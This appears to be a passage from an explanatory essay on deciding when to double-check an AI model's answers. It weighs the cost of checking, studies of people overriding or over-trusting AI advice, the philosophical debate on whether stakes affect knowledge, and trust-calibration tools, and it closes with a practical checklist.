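The page is a better check than asking the assistant again because its content doesn't depend on the assistant. Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, imagines a man who weighs his coffee beans on his best scale and then wonders whether the scale still works. He can't find out by weighing the beans on it again, but he can by using a second scale, even one he trusts a little less.

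Ruth should also know when to stop checking. In *Why Double-Check?*, Woodard defends checking things we already know, but accepts that checking again eventually becomes irrational. If county pages give the wrong deadline one time in 500, Ruth's expected loss from relying on the page is about half a minute, so a two-minute call to confirm the deadline isn't worth making.

*Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that slow connections, expensive mobile data and a lack of local reference sources make answers harder to check in some places, where gaps in the training data also make the answers less dependable. If Ruth could check only by travelling an hour to the county office, the rule would favour relying on the date, although the risk to her vote would be just as great. She would have even more reason to register early.

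Working all this out for every question would take longer than most checks. Weatherson notes that a fixed habit, such as always checking that the door is locked, may work better than deciding each time. Ruth could always check answers about deadlines, medicine doses and payments, and rely on those about kitchen conversions. She should still look up the answers she selects by rolling her die, to keep her record fair.

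### Compared with what?

An assistant that is wrong 12 percent of the time may still be Ruth's best source. Suppose the county's website is down, and the deadline she half remembers from the last election differs from the one the assistant gives. If her memory is right 60 percent of the time, she should prefer the assistant's date. Better still, she can act by the earlier of the two dates, which is safe if either is right.

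A hurried search can be worse than no search. If Ruth opens the first result and it gives the right date for her county only 80 percent of the time, she will make more mistakes by always believing it over the assistant than by not searching. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) counts two kinds of mistake in verification, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. People who think of checking as the safe choice tend to forget that it can lead them to reject a right answer.

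Too much caution also wastes time. If Ruth asks 30 questions a week like the one about flour and checks every answer, she will spend an hour to avoid one or two errors that would have lost her about seven minutes in all.

People can lose even more by overruling good advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5 percent of cases, and it was correct in about two thirds of those. They were right about 64 percent of the time, but would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had always followed the AI.

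Their doubts were somewhat informative. They overrode 39 percent of the wrong advice and 28 percent of the right advice, so a feeling that the AI was wrong had a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. That is much too weak to justify reversing an answer that already has a 75 percent chance of being right. In everyday use, a doubt like this is a better reason to check an answer than to reject it.

People who know a subject well can be better at deciding when to rely on an AI's answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates built on now-outdated models. On some questions, the players gave their own answer, saw suggestions from two AIs, and then chose a final answer. Teams of people and AIs did better than either alone. The players missed 3.9 percent of their chances to adopt a correct suggestion, and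 wrong suggestions misled them 1.7 percent of the time. They were much more likely to reject a correct suggestion when the other AI agreed with their wrong answer.

These teams had an unusual advantage because the questions were designed to suit a mixture of human and AI strengths. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Ruth is more like the trivia players when she asks about bread, and more like the car buyers when she asks about a subject she doesn't know.

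Ruth can also leave a question open. If she is only curious about when a clock tower went up, she needn't check the assistant's date or believe it. People easily forget this option when an assistant is available. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice that was usually wrong nearly stopped participants from saying they didn't know. When they weren't paid for accuracy, they answered more questions than people without the AI but were correct about a third as often. Paying them for correct answers made them consult the AI less and do better.

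### Do high stakes change what she knows?

Ruth might feel that she doesn't need to check the deadline because she already knows it. Philosophers disagree about whether having more to lose can stop a person from knowing something, or only changes what they should do with that knowledge.

Jason Stanley made the first view prominent in 2005 with two cases about a bank. Hannah and her wife Sarah want to deposit their paychecks on a Friday, but the line is long. Hannah remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, so she suggests coming back the next day. In the first case, nothing depends on the deposit. In the second, they need the money in the account to pay an important bill. The bank will in fact be open, and Hannah has the same evidence both times. On Stanley's view, she knows in the first case that the bank will be open, but in the second she doesn't know this.

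In *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, Fantl and McGrath (2019) reach a similar conclusion from the principle that if you know something, you can rely on it. Whether evidence is good enough to rely on can depend on the stakes, so unless knowledge requires certainty, whether you know something can too. They accept this reluctantly, because it has odd consequences. A traveller who knows where a train stops may lose that knowledge when she learns she has an important interview there, and perhaps regain it if the interview is cancelled.

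Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, rejects the principle. In her best-known example, a surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the diseased left kidney. That afternoon, she checks the patient's notes before operating. A nurse tells a puzzled student that the surgeon of course knows which kidney it is, but should still check because removing the wrong one would be terrible. Brown concludes that the amount of evidence we need before acting depends on the situation, and that knowledge is sometimes more than we need and sometimes not enough.

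Weatherson (2024) argues in *Interests* that the stakes can change what we know, though he says most philosophers who write about such cases think they change only what we should do. Suppose someone knows from a reliable book that the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415, but sensibly refuses to bet everything on it. To explain her refusal, she would have to say that the battle was in 1415 but might not have been, which sounds like a contradiction. Weatherson admits that every position on these cases, including his own, has some strange consequence. He also accepts that people can reasonably check what they know, so Brown's surgeon no longer seems to him a decisive objection.

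Surveys of ordinary speakers haven't settled whether stakes affect what people count as knowledge. Moruzzi, Romero and colleagues (2019), in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, presented versions of the bank cases in 14 languages and found no effect of stakes at any site. But *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, which covers 17 populations in 11 countries, reports that the result tends to depend on the question asked. Studies rarely find an effect when they ask whether someone with fixed evidence knows, but they consistently find one when they ask how much evidence she would need to collect. In *The Stakes Effect*, more people took back a claim to knowledge after the stakes rose.

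The dispute makes little difference to Ruth. With a 12 percent chance of error, few people on either side would say that she knows the deadline, and both sides would tell her to look it up. The dispute matters more when her evidence is stronger, and then mainly for what she can tell other people. On Fantl and McGrath's view, someone with nothing at stake might know a date that Ruth doesn't know, even though they have the same evidence.

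She would go wrong if she combined half of each view. According to Brown, she can say by everyday standards that she knows something, even when a lot depends on it. According to Fantl and McGrath, she can rely on whatever she knows. If she accepts both claims, she will say "I know this, so I don't need to check" about the answers that most need checking.

### Tools that try to adjust trust

Some researchers want software to help users with these decisions. They call the goal trust calibration, which means matching a person's trust to how reliable the system is. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes three approaches, none of which works every time: showing users information such as the system's uncertainty, making them think before they accept an answer, and teaching them about the system's limits.

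*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that users' ability to recognize when a system is unreliable matters more than their average level of trust. A tool that only makes people more suspicious won't help, because they will reject more right answers along with the wrong ones. The car-price experiment shows how hard it is to recognize when a system is unreliable. The AI combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on the car's specifications, and some participants could see both. These participants followed the AI's advice more often when the assessments agreed, although the advice was right 75 percent of the time whether they agreed or not. When the assessments disagreed, seeing this made no difference to what people did.

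*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a small testbed designed to adjust users' trust during a conversation. Fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, across 144 recorded steps. The software estimated how much each person trusted the chatbot and how trustworthy the chatbot was, and displayed a message when the two scores were too far apart. People who seemed too trusting saw a warning to verify the output. When this warning appeared on its own, their trust score did not change in 21 of 26 steps.

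The software took the chatbot's starting score, 92.5 percent, from a general test of language models, so it classed all 15 people as too distrustful before they had asked anything. Its message for distrustful users began, "The system performs well in general." This design repeats Ruth's original mistake of relying on a general record. Ding and colleagues conclude that a future version should start from evidence about the kind of task at hand, or give no verdict until it has some.

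The software was also meant to be most sensitive where mistakes matter most, so the researchers set the strictest limit for legal tasks. But it intervened least often on those tasks, because the gaps between the scores happened to be smaller. The study had few participants, and researchers entered the evidence about the chatbot by hand, so it is more useful for finding faults in the design than for learning how people in general respond to warnings.

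Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to the goal of calibrating trust. They argue that it makes sense only when a question has a right answer that someone can check and the person's options and goals are already settled. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail with a storm approaching, and an AI correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the answer was justified, but nobody had asked whether she needed the shortest path, or whether she should wait or turn back.

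They accept that it suits well-defined questions, and the deadline is one. Their objection is stronger for a question such as whether Ruth should move to another county, because no later check could establish that the advice was right. The objection is useful even for the deadline, because Ruth could spend a long time working out how far to trust the date and never notice that she could register today.

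### A checklist

1. Decide what you would do differently if the answer were wrong. If nothing would change, don't check.
2. Estimate what an error would cost, and whether you would notice it in time to put it right.
3. Take your estimate of the chance of error from the most similar questions that you or someone else has checked. Be more cautious if few sources state the fact, if it changes, or if it holds only in one place.
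4. Adjust that estimate for signs in the answer, such as a hedge or a different reply when you ask again.
5. Find the cheapest check that doesn't depend on the assistant and would probably catch the error.
6. Check if the chance of error times its cost is greater than the cost of checking. Otherwise, rely on the answer, unless you have a better source.
7. If you can't check, choose the action that does least harm if the answer is wrong, such as registering early.
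8. If you do check, write down the result, whether the answer was right or wrong.
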